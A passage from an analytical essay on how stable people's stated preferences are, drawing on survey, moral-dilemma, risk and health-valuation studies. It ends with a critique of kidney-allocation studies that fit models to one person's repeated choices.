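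Simonson's account is most plausible for things people can try, such as a pillow. It is less useful to a health authority, since most respondents will never experience a policy for allocating kidneys in that way. If they have a hidden preference about the policy, something other than direct experience will have to reveal it.

### The dispute over political opinions

Political scientists have had a similar argument since 1964, when Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. He used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers to policy questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 that earlier answers didn't help predict later ones.) On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business,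 the correlation over four years was about as high as over two. Gradual changes of mind should have added up and made the four-year correlation lower. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on the question and the rest gave more or less random answers, which he called non-attitudes.

Christopher Achen offered a different explanation in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). Perhaps each person has a stable opinion, and each answer combines that opinion with a new random error. The correlation would then be low but would not fall with time. When Achen corrected for such errors, the opinions looked very stable, and he attributed the errors mostly to vague questions. Ansolabehere's *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error* also lists inattentive respondents as a source of error.

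If Achen is right, asking several questions about the same subject should help, because the errors will partly cancel out. Suppose that people's stable views on government spending have a variance of 4, and that the error in each answer has a variance of 6. The correlation between answers to one question in two interviews is 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. Averaging k questions reduces the error variance to 6/k, provided that the errors are independent, so the correlation becomes:

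r = 4 / (4 + 6/k)

The middle column of the table shows the result. The last column shows what it would be if one unit of the error variance came from something that affects every answer in the same interview, such as a news story that morning. Averaging cannot remove this part, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.8.

| Questions averaged | Correlation with independent errors | Correlation when part of the error is shared |
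|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Real surveys show much the same pattern. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged people's answers to many questions on broad subjects such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. The averages grew steadily more stable as more questions were included, and their stability could approach that of party identification, the sense of belonging to a party. They also explained how people voted for president much better than single answers did, so they measured something that mattered outside the survey.

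But a rising correlation does not by itself refute Converse. Suppose that 40% of people have a firm view, evenly split between the two sides, and always answer accordingly. The other 60% toss a coin for each question. The correlation for one question is again 0.4. Averaging five questions pulls the coin-tossers towards the middle and leaves the others at the extremes, which raises the correlation to 0.77, exactly as in Achen's model. But while averaging brings scores closer to each person's opinion in Achen's model, in Converse's it gives most people a moderate score that reflects no opinion.

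*Static stability and evolving constraint* analyses surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s that interviewed the same people repeatedly. After allowing for measurement error, it finds surprisingly stable preferences at every level of political sophistication. This counts somewhat against Converse, who expected non-attitudes mainly among people who paid little attention to politics. Lauderdale and colleagues divide the variation in answers into a part that ideology predicts, a part that is stable but peculiar to the person, and an unstable part. The unstable part contains both measurement error and non-attitudes, which they do not try to separate.

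Zaller and Feldman disagree with both sides, suggesting that people answer from whatever ideas come to mind. Suppose that 70% of the considerations a woman might recall favour a new housing programme, and that she answers from the first one she thinks of. She will support the programme 70% of the time, and two of her answers will match with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Over many interviews, her average will settle near 70%. That is a stable quantity to measure, but it reflects a balance of considerations rather than a hidden "yes" that the survey failed to record. Zaller has since acknowledged that the model of public opinion he later developed from this idea overlooks some attitudes that political leaders find harder to shape.

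Averaging reveals stable preferences on broad subjects. An average of 20 questions may reliably show that someone favours an active government, but still be a poor guide to whether she would accept a particular rent subsidy at a particular cost. Likewise, the health authority choosing among three policies could average only over questions that measure the trade-off between life-years and fairness.

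### Correcting for mistakes

Averaging helps with errors that are as likely to raise an answer as lower it, but not with errors that go in the same direction each time, as when people give dollar amounts too much weight because they have to answer in dollars. Some economists therefore use a psychological model of the distortion to infer the "true" preference.

Health economists often use a question called the standard gamble. A respondent imagines living with an illness and considers a treatment that will restore full health with probability p and otherwise kill her. The value of living with the illness is the probability at which she is indifferent about taking the treatment, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker argued in 2001 that these values tend to be too high, because people give extra weight to losses and misjudge probabilities, and proposed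 formulas to correct the values.

A simplified version with only the extra weight on losses shows how this works. Let U be the value of living with the illness. The treatment offers a gain of 1 − U and risks a loss of U. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the respondent is indifferent when:

p(1 − U) = λ(1 − p)U, which gives U = p / (p + λ(1 − p))

With p = 0.9 and λ = 2, the corrected value is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. A treatment that cured the illness would now be worth 0.18 per year instead of 0.10. The correction is justified only if the extra weight on losses is a mistake. A respondent who thinks carefully and still gives the risk of death double weight would have good reason to object to the new number.

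Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification. In their view, it treats each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell and assumes that removing the faults will reveal consistent preferences. They ask readers to imagine a cafeteria customer with perfect information, attention and self-control. She might still want cake more when it is at the front of the display than when it is at the back. She has made no error of reasoning, so correcting errors would not produce a single ranking of cake and fruit. Such a ranking might exist, but the psychology of choice does not guarantee it.

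This objection does not rule out every correction. If a respondent reads a 10% risk as 1%, an analyst can point out the mistake, and she will probably want to change her answer. She only has to recognise the mistake, which doesn't require a complete set of underlying preferences. The Israeli road-safety answers are much harder to correct, because they favoured one programme in the choice task and the other in the matching task. To recover a true value for preventing a casualty, an analyst would have to decide which task distorts it, and the disagreement doesn't show which one does. People also don't always regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, the two students stood by their preference reversals.

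## How often do people change their answer when asked again?

An analyst who can't tell whether a respondent's answers reflect an underlying preference can at least ask her the same question twice. Researchers have repeated questions about moral dilemmas, gambles, illnesses and environmental policies. But they report the results in different units, and the same person can look steady by one measure and erratic by another.

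### Measuring stability

For ratings and scores, researchers usually report the test-retest correlation, which shows how well people keep their positions relative to one another. Psychologists often accept 0.7 as adequate, but only by convention. The correlation does not show how many people changed sides. If everyone's rating rises by two points on a seven-point scale, the correlation is still 1, even though some people have gone from opposing an act to approving of it. And when nearly everyone gives the same answer, a few changed answers can make the correlation low.

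For choices, the simplest measure is retest agreement, the chance that two answers by the same person to the same question are the same. Suppose a person picks option A with probability p every time, whatever she said before. Her two answers match if both are A or both are B:

retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Response stability is the share of a person's answers that match her most frequent one. Over many repetitions, it approaches p, the probability that she picks A, or 1 − p if she usually picks B. Someone who picks A 86% of the time therefore has a response stability of 86%, but a retest agreement of only 76% (0.86² + 0.14²).

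A person who tosses a coin for every answer has a retest agreement of 50%, but her response stability is higher because whichever option comes up more often counts as her usual answer. It averages about 62% if she answers ten times, since ten tosses rarely split evenly, and 75% if she answers three times.

Some researchers report kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. When two options are equally popular, kappa is twice the agreement minus 1, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6.

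Very different groups can also have the same rate of retest agreement. If everyone picks their favourite option 89% of the time, agreement is about 80%. It is also 80% if six people in ten never change their answer and the other four answer by coin toss. Asking one question twice cannot distinguish these groups.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

People generally expect moral judgments to be steadier than tastes, and would want a reason if a friend condemned capital punishment on Monday and defended it on Tuesday. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested this expectation with six dilemmas, each asking whether someone should cause one death to save five people. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". They saw the dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart, with the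 characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The analysis covers 288 people for the first two sessions and 241 for the third.

| Dilemma | Correlation, sessions 1–2 | Switched sides, sessions 1–2 | Correlation, sessions 2–3 | Switched sides, sessions 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 16% | 0.68 | 17% |
| Redirect poison gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 20% | 0.65 | 16% |
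| Push a man off a footbridge | 0.72 | 10% | 0.85 | 7% |
| Kill a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 8% | 0.69 | 6% |
| Kill a fellow hostage | 0.66 | 16% | 0.74 | 15% |
| Sacrifice a baby while hiding from soldiers | 0.74 | 12% | 0.77 | 10% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 14% | 0.74 | 12% |

Between the first two sessions, 49% of ratings changed. About a quarter of the verdicts changed, with 14% of ratings crossing the midpoint and another 11% moving onto or off it. Those who crossed moved 3.6 points on average, which is more than wavering around the middle. The correlation can mislead. For example, the organ dilemma had the second-lowest correlation but the fewest people switching sides, probably because most people gave similar answers.

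Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong considered several explanations and found little support for any of them. One was that dilemmas produce unusually unstable answers because they set moral concerns against each other. But the correlation of 0.66 was within the range of 0.44 to 0.82 that earlier studies had found for other moral questionnaires. This comparison is rough because those studies used different scales and intervals. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas more directly with two general moral questionnaires and found them about equally stable.

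Growing confidence could not explain why anyone changed sides, though it might have made participants' ratings more extreme. Among the ratings that changed but stayed on the same side, only 45% became more extreme. The switching was spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few erratic ones. A third of participants switched sides on one dilemma, 16% on two and about 5% on three or more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of switching on each dilemma, about 40% would never have switched, which is close to the actual 46%.

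For a decision model, it matters most whether people changed their minds for a reason. People who reasoned their way to a new view would be likely to keep it, but participants who switched sides between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of switching again a week later. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted who would switch. About 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these people accounted for only 19% of the switches.

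This evidence is weaker than it looks. Between the second and third sessions, 12% of answers switched sides, and the odds of switching were five times higher for people who had switched before. Together these figures imply that roughly a third of the earlier switchers switched again, compared with about 9% of everyone else. Perhaps two-thirds of the earlier switchers therefore kept their new view for at least a week, and some may have had reasons they later forgot. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misreport why they judge as they do, and suggest that giving participants arguments between sessions would be a better test.

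One dilemma is a poor basis for describing a person. Researchers sometimes use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, but about one participant in seven would be classified differently if asked again a week later.

### Attitudes to risk

Researchers have measured people's willingness to take risks with both questionnaires and choices between gambles, so the stability of the two can be compared. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, and repeated them with 109 of these people six months later. For questionnaires about attitudes, such as "Are you generally a risk-taking person?", the average correlation between the two sessions was 0.68. For questions about actual habits, such as smoking and gambling, it was 0.65. For tasks in which people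 chose between lotteries or inflated a simulated balloon that might burst, it was 0.46. A general score that captured what the questionnaires had in common had a correlation of 0.85.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 358 measures and 579,114 respondents in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, and found a larger gap. Their estimates of reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, averaged 0.61 for attitude questions, 0.60 for habits and 0.25 for choice tasks. Measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than those with one.

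Part of the explanation may be that the questionnaires and the tasks require different kinds of thinking. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer a general question about risk by recalling similar episodes from their lives, which they can do again six months later. A choice between unfamiliar lotteries gives them little to recall, so they have to construct a preference from whatever stands out in the task. Payments in these tasks may also be too small for people to care much.

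However, the stable answers barely predict the unstable ones. In the Basel and Berlin study, the attitude questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.06 with the choice tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues also found weak agreement between types of measure, and differences in reliability explained very little of that weakness. An analyst who replaced lottery choices with a questionnaire would get steadier scores, but might be measuring something different.

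Some choice tasks give stable results. *Measuring time and risk preferences* tested two tasks that measure patience and attitudes to risk, and reports high reliability and very stable results over time. The estimates matched people's own accounts of their financial decisions fairly well, but were largely uncorrelated with their decisions in other areas of life.

### Choices about health and the environment

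Governments rely more directly on discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ on several attributes and an analyst infers how much weight they give each attribute. Gamper, Holzner and colleagues, in *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, asked members of the public in Germany and France to choose between two health states in each of 16 pairs, with each state described by 11 attributes. Two other studies used face-to-face interviews. Xie, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, gave people in China ten similar choices, and Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues, in *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques*, gave people in Indonesia seven.

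In environmental economics, Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues (2014) gave the same people the same online choice tasks a year apart. By contrast, *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* describes a questionnaire that repeated a question.

| Study | Time between answers | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|
| Gamper and colleagues, Germany | 4–6 weeks | 80.2% |
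| Gamper and colleagues, France | 4–6 weeks | 70.6% |
| Xie and colleagues, China | 2 weeks | 76.4% |
| Purba and colleagues, Indonesia | 2 weeks | 72.5% |
| Schaafsma and colleagues | 1 year | 57% |
| Survey of Kenyan adolescents | Same survey | 57.9% |

Gamper and colleagues conclude that people's answers reflect stable preferences rather than guesses or moods. This is fair for the German sample as a whole, which had a kappa of 0.605, but less so for the French sample, which had a kappa of 0.411. Even with 80% agreement, about three of a person's 16 choices change. Some people may have guessed often while others never did.

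Purba and colleagues also used time trade-off, which asks how many years of life people would give up for better health. When people were asked again, the relative importance of the health problems stayed the same with time trade-off but shifted in the choice experiment. In the Chinese study, the order of importance was fairly stable under both methods. With samples of 226 and 162 people, the difference between the two countries could easily be due to chance.

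### Switching on purpose

These researchers all hoped that people would treat the second question as they had treated the first. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, studied what people do when they know a question is a repeat. They asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. In one part, the repetitions were far apart and unannounced. In a later part, the students were told in advance that they would answer each question three times in a row. The computer picked one round at random from the two parts and paid only for that, so a student could not build a mixed portfolio of lotteries.

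Of the students, 90% changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71% did so even when the repetitions came in a row.

Almost all the switching happened on four hard questions. On each of these, between 39% and 51% of students switched at least once across three repetitions spaced far apart, compared with at most 6% on each of the other questions. In one hard question, students chose between an equal chance of $0.50 or $4.50 and a safer lottery that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. In an easy question, they chose between a certain $4.25 and a lottery that usually paid less than a dollar and at best $4.80.

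The headline figure of 90% overstates how erratic the students were. At these switching rates, about nine in ten students would switch on at least one of the four questions even if each question were independent of the others. A student who switches among three answers still gives one matching pair, so a switching rate of 45% means that 70% of pairs agree. That is close to the agreement in the French and Indonesian health surveys, although the students answered within a single session.

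Agranov and Ortoleva think that most students who switched between consecutive answers did so deliberately, and forgetting cannot explain these switches. On hard questions, students took a median of 7 seconds to give their first answer and only 2 seconds for each of the next two, about the time needed to move the mouse, so they were probably not reconsidering. Among those who had switched, 79% said afterwards that they had done so on purpose, most often to hedge or to spread the risk. At another point in the experiment, students could pay five cents to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who merely found the lotteries equally good would have had no reason to pay.

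People also switched deliberately when the stakes were higher and in other kinds of choice. When 26 students at the California Institute of Technology answered one question three times for prizes of up to $45, half switched. Of 47 students choosing between $12 now plus $10 in two weeks and $3 now plus $22 in two weeks, 34% switched. Of 57 choosing between giving three people $13 each and giving them a larger total split very unequally, 42% switched.

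Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their data do not rule out preferences that vary from second to second. Telling people in advance about the three repetitions may also encourage them to vary their answers. But Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, found the same persistent switching in a new experiment, and linked it to conflicts between salient features of the lotteries rather than to the difficulty of the task. If some people like to mix their answers, an analyst who treats every switch as an error will underestimate how well they know what they want.

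### What makes a change more likely

The best predictor of whether people will change their answer is how evenly the options are matched. When researchers narrow down the point at which a person is indifferent between two options, the last few choices are very close. *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated one of these close choices for each participant, and 70.8% of the answers were the same. *Ambiguity preferences for health* did the same with health choices, and 76% of the answers matched. Yet when its participants repeated the whole procedure, their indifference points correlated at about 0.92 with those from the first round. So people can change their answers to choices near their indifference point even when that point is stable.

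Two options can be worth nearly the same amount of money without being evenly matched. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions offered 17 tokens for certain or an equal chance of 17 or 18. The expected values differed by half a token, or about two cents, but only 6% of students ever switched, because the gamble could never pay less than the certain option. People switch when each option is better in some way that matters to them.

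Survey designers therefore face a trade-off between consistent answers and informative ones. In a Bradley–Terry model, log-odds of 3 imply 91% retest agreement, while log-odds of 1 imply 61%. A survey full of easy questions will look reliable, but designers will learn little about the weights from it, because almost any sensible weights would produce the same answers. They can learn how people trade one thing for another from the close questions, which people answer least consistently.

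People are also less likely to repeat their answer exactly when asked for a precise one. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* reports a small retest in which 47 of 48 people gave the same answer about whether they would have a test. Of the 43 who both times chose a range for how much they would pay, 25 chose the same range. Only 14 of 42 gave exactly the same amount. The high agreement about having the test is limited evidence of stability, since most people wanted it anyway. Different amounts don't always show a real change either, since a person who says £100 and later £110 has hardly changed her mind.

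The interval between answers matters less than one might expect, at least over weeks. In the Kenyan survey and the lottery experiments, people often gave different answers on the same day, which would be rare if answers changed mainly because views slowly changed. Over years, some real change in views probably adds to this inconsistency. Bagaïni and colleagues found that correlations between repeated answers fell substantially as the interval grew, especially for attitudes and habits. Correlations for choice tasks were lower to begin with, so they had less room to fall. For attitude questions, stability was highest in middle age.

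People seem to change their answers less when a question is familiar, though the evidence for this is less direct. The most reliable risk measures, at 0.91, were about smoking. People know how much they smoke, but addiction may also keep their answers the same. For *Choice consistency and preference stability in test-retests of discrete choice experiment*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet surveyed the same people three times over two years. People who felt more certain of a choice were more likely to repeat it, and a choice's complexity mattered less over time, probably because people learned from answering. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the correlation rose from 0.66 between the first two sessions to 0.74 between the next two. But Agranov and Ortoleva's students still switched answers near the end of the experiment, after seeing every question several times.

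### Steady averages and unsteady people

Suppose that each of 1,000 people has a 0.6 probability of choosing policy A over policy B each time they are asked. Their retest agreement is 52%, so about 480 will change their answer in a second survey. Roughly 600 will choose A each time, because about as many people switch to A as switch away from it. The share choosing A will typically differ by about two percentage points between the surveys.

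Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 Germans twice, two weeks apart, for *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*. Each time, participants ranked nine problems, such as pain, loneliness and exhaustion, and gave each a weight. Only 42% put the same problem first both times. About 83% gave the same answer when asked whether the worst possible health was better or worse than death, but their answers about how much better or worse changed. Each person's weights implied a ranking of all the health states, and the correlation between the rankings from the two sessions was just 0.26.

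The average weights barely changed between the two surveys. On the scale from death to full health, the mean loss of value from a health problem was 0.08 both times, and the average losses for particular problems differed by about 0.004. A health service that uses one set of values for everybody could therefore have used either survey. Either would have been much less useful to a doctor who wanted to know what a particular patient valued, because that patient's answers might be quite different two weeks later.

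Public decisions often need only averages. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of how people value health gains in different age groups, says that whether each respondent is consistent matters less to a decision maker than whether repeating the study would produce the same overall findings. The health authority in the earlier example could likewise use an average weight on life-years if the average was well above or below 0.6, the threshold at which the recommended policy changes.

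Surveying more people won't help, though, if something pushes most answers in the same direction, as the method of asking did in the Israeli road-safety experiment. An average can also stay the same while the preferences behind it change. Schaafsma and colleagues found that the preferences in their fitted models had changed significantly after a year, although their estimates of what people would pay remained stable. Such changes usually go unnoticed because, as *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* points out, most environmental valuation studies survey people only once.

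A steady average also doesn't show how many people have a view at all. If 70% of respondents choose A in every survey, every respondent might lean towards A, or 40% might firmly favour it while the rest answer at random with even odds. An authority that only has to pick the more popular policy can ignore the difference. If it wants to claim that most people support A, it needs repeated answers from the same people to find out which is true.

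## Can a detailed value model be fitted to one person's answers?

Some decision tools, such as software that helps a doctor apply her own priorities, need one person's weights rather than averages across people. An analyst has to estimate those weights from her answers. If her values are stable, more answers should give better estimates, because random errors tend to cancel out. Two studies of kidney allocation tested this by giving the same people 60 choices at a time on several days and fitting a new model to each day's answers.

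### Up to 600 choices from one person

Boerstler and colleagues recruited people online, mostly in the United States, and asked them which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. In Study One, the patients differed in the life they would gain, their child dependents, their past drinking and their criminal record. In Study Two, they differed in life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they could work after the transplant.

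The researchers generated most pairs at random, but they included the same six pairs in every session, and in Study Two they showed each of the six twice per session. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three to divide people. In one of the divisive pairs, Patient A would gain 25 years, had two dependents, had waited five years and could work 10 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent, had waited seven years and could work 30 hours a week. Participants chose A 63% of the time. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the attributes to make repeats harder to recognise.

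In Study Two, response stability averaged 86% to 88% on the three contested pairs and about 99% on the easy ones. Individual stability on the contested pairs ranged from 50% to 100%. Allowing for that spread, retest agreement was roughly 80%, about the same as in the German health survey. Only five of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. In Study One, with 19 people in the analysis, only one of the three supposedly contested pairs really divided participants, and response stability on that pair was 90%.

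Accidental selections do not explain the changes. In Study Two, participants saw a window for confirming each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain the changes either, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one contested pair, they spent an average of 13.7 seconds on those answers, compared with 9.1 seconds when they made their usual choice. The amount of information alone is also not enough to explain the changes. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on all five attributes, just as in the contested pairs, yet response stability was 99%.

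The closeness of the two patients' scores mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and used it to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores for that person. On the contested pairs, people with smaller gaps changed their answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between gap size and response stability.

### Comparing models instead of answers

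Six repeated pairs give little evidence of how a person would judge millions of others. So Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's choices and used it to predict every possible comparison, 6,561 of them in Study One and 5.76 million in Study Two. They measured model stability as the share of comparisons for which the models from two sessions predicted the same choice of patient. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes much as the Bradley–Terry model does, and random forests, which combine many decision trees and can capture if-then rules.

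The researchers used two comparisons to interpret the results. One was between models of different people. The other used an artificial chooser that answered the same questions by a fixed rule and never made a mistake. In Study Two, it gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer. If the patients had waited equally long, it compared them on dependents, then life gained, then obesity, then working hours.

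| Average agreement between models | Study One, random forest | Study One, logistic | Study Two, random forest | Study Two, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75% | 80% | 73% | 78% |
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| Artificial chooser, different sessions | 88% | 90% | 89% | 89% |

The models fitted to real people agreed less from session to session than those fitted to the artificial chooser. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that participants changed how they made decisions. The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

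That surprise comes partly from the method. The comparison between different people used models trained on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the same-person comparison used models trained on only about 60 answers each. Models trained on fewer answers contain more error, which makes any two models agree less. If the researchers had trained the models of different people on one session each, those models would probably have agreed on fewer than 73% of comparisons, and the agreement between models of the same person would have looked higher relative to that figure.

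The artificial chooser's own result is just as informative. It never wavered, yet two sets of its answers produced models that disagreed on about one comparison in nine. For linear models, a little geometry shows how large a difference in weights this represents. Think of each model's weights as an arrow, with one direction for each attribute. If the differences between patients are spread evenly in all directions, then

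agreement = 1 − θ/180°

where θ is the angle between the two arrows. An agreement of 89% corresponds to an angle of about 20°. In a model with two attributes, that is roughly the gap between weighting them equally and giving one of them twice the weight of the other. An agreement of 83%, the average for real people in Study Two, corresponds to about 31°, or the gap between equal weights and weights of four to one.

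In the health authority example, equal weights lead to the compromise policy C, and a weight of two to one on life-years leads to policy A. Sixty answers estimate the weights of five attributes less precisely than they would the weights of two, so even someone with perfectly consistent values can get noticeably different models on different days.

### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, ran a larger version in 2025. Participants compared patients on eight attributes, including the chance that the body would reject the kidney, in up to five sessions about two days apart. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and only 132 in all five. When a pair was repeated, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They did this least often when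 seven of the eight attributes favoured the same patient.

This study corrected model stability for chance, using the same idea as kappa:

model stability = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of random comparisons on which two sessions' models pick the same patient. Expected agreement is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each model picks the left-hand patient. Two models that each pick the left-hand patient half the time would match on 50% of comparisons by chance. If they actually match on 80%, their model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

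Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median on response stability and again on model stability, which produced four groups. To see how many attributes each person relied on, they calculated how much each attribute contributed to the fitted model's predictions and summarised the result as an entropy:

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + s₈ ln s₈)

Here s₁ is the first attribute's share of the total importance, s₂ is the second's, and so on. The entropy is 0 if one attribute decides everything, about 1.39 if four matter equally, and about 2.08 if all eight do.

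| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People | Attributes in the fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few at first, and fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at first, but fewer over time |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most, with large shifts in importance |

Entropy fell modestly across sessions. Its correlation with session number was −0.23 among people whose answers and models were both stable, and −0.19 among people with stable answers but unstable models. In both groups, the leading attribute gained importance as the sessions went on.

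The groups also differed in how well a model could predict their choices. The researchers trained neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. With a network based on the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. When the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together, the gap shrank to 5 points, but only because GPT-2 did worse with every group.

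Erratic answers are hard to predict whatever their cause, so a gap like this does not show that the unstable group's values had changed. If someone gives her usual answer to a pair 80% of the time, even a model with her exact weights will be wrong 20% of the time.

The grouping is rough. Splitting people at the median labels about half of them unstable however stable everyone is, and a few different answers could have put people near the median in the other group. The score used for the split on model stability also adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so unless the researchers adjusted for missing sessions, someone who completed three would score lower than an equally consistent person who completed five.

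### Would steady values with random errors look any different?

Both papers conclude that many participants changed how they decide, because their models differed. But a person's models can also differ if her weights stay the same and she makes random errors. Results from the artificial chooser cannot rule this out, because it makes no errors. In Study Two, the average response stability across the six repeated pairs was 93%. If the other pairs were similar, about four of the 60 answers in each session went against the person's usual choice.

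The artificial chooser's rule is also unusually easy to learn. Waiting time took one of four values at random, so two patients had waited equally long in only a quarter of the random pairs. A model that learned only the importance of waiting time would therefore get about seven in eight pairs right, because it would be correct on the three-quarters in which waiting times differed and would guess half of the rest correctly. If a person really trades off five attributes, a model has to learn more from the same number of answers.

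A fairer comparison would use each participant's own weights and error rate, estimated from all her sessions. The analyst would simulate new answers with both held constant, fit a model to each simulated session, and measure how often those models agreed. They would almost certainly agree less than 89% of the time, but it is unclear how much less. Neither paper reports this control, even in its appendix. Boerstler and colleagues did check whether arbitrary choices in training could explain the disagreement. For each person, they compared the best model with others that were 4% to 6% less accurate, and these agreed on 90% to 98% of comparisons. The training procedure was therefore fairly reliable, but this check does not show what happens when the answers contain errors.

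Random error can change the fitted model's recommendation even when a respondent's values stay the same. Suppose the respondent in the health authority example has a fixed 65% chance of choosing the life-years option on every question, so her true weight is always 0.65 and policy A is always right for her. In about one session in six, she will by chance choose life-years 35 times or fewer out of 60, and the fitted model will recommend C. Two of her sessions will lead to different policies about 28% of the time.

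Keswani and colleagues argue that instability in their study was more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often when they found a choice difficult, when their models used more attributes and when they took longer to decide. The link with difficulty does not support this conclusion, because a Bradley–Terry model with constant weights also predicts more changes on close choices, where a small random error can change the answer.

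Errors can make a person seem to use more attributes than she does. A model fitted to a few dozen answers will give some weight to attributes she ignores, because they happen to correlate with her errors. If she later answers more carefully, the same model will make her seem to use fewer. So the falling entropy in the two groups with stable answers has at least three possible explanations: fatigue, a settled view of what matters, and fewer errors around the same weights.

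For the group that was unstable on both measures, the paper also reports that shifts in the attributes' importance grew strongly across sessions (correlation 0.74). But this measure is a running total of squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it can never fall. It would rise for anyone whose fitted weights fluctuated around a constant average.

Other results are harder to explain by constant errors. Models from two sessions agreed slightly less when more time had passed between the sessions, with a correlation of −0.12. If weights and error rates had both stayed the same, the gap should have made no difference. Predictions also became less accurate for sessions further from the one used for training. In the group that was unstable on both measures, this decline was significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions. Some participants' weights probably drifted,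 though they may also have answered more carelessly later on. The change over about a week was small, and it also occurred in stable participants. For models trained on the second session, prediction errors rose faster in the most stable group than in the least stable one.

Data from Study Two and the 2025 study could support a more direct test, because participants saw each repeated pair twice in the same session. If people only make random errors, two answers from the same session should differ as often as two answers from different days, but if their values change from day to day, answers from different days should differ more often. Neither paper reports this comparison.

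In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) ran the missing control in a neighbouring field, the study of how people learn from rewards. In one task, 69 people repeatedly chose one picture from a pair, learning from experience which picture in each pair paid off more often. They did the task again five weeks later. The researchers used a model to estimate how quickly each person learned from gains and from losses, and how consistently they picked the option they currently valued more. For the control, they simulated 100 people whose parameters stayed exactly the same, and fitted the model to them twice.

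The table shows the correlation between the two sets of estimates. The standard method fits each person separately. The hierarchical method also uses the rest of the group's answers, which keeps one person's odd answers from producing extreme estimates.

| What the model estimated | Simulated people, standard | Real people, standard | Simulated people, hierarchical | Real people, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
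| Learning from gains | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Learning from losses | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Consistency of choice | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

With the standard method, simulated people who never changed had correlations as low as 0.44. An analyst who expected a correlation near 1 would have mistaken much of this shortfall for change. Real people had correlations well below those of the simulated people on every parameter, so estimation error explains only part of their shortfall. They may have changed, or the model may have described them badly to begin with. The kidney studies might also have a gap that estimation error doesn't explain, but its size is unknown.

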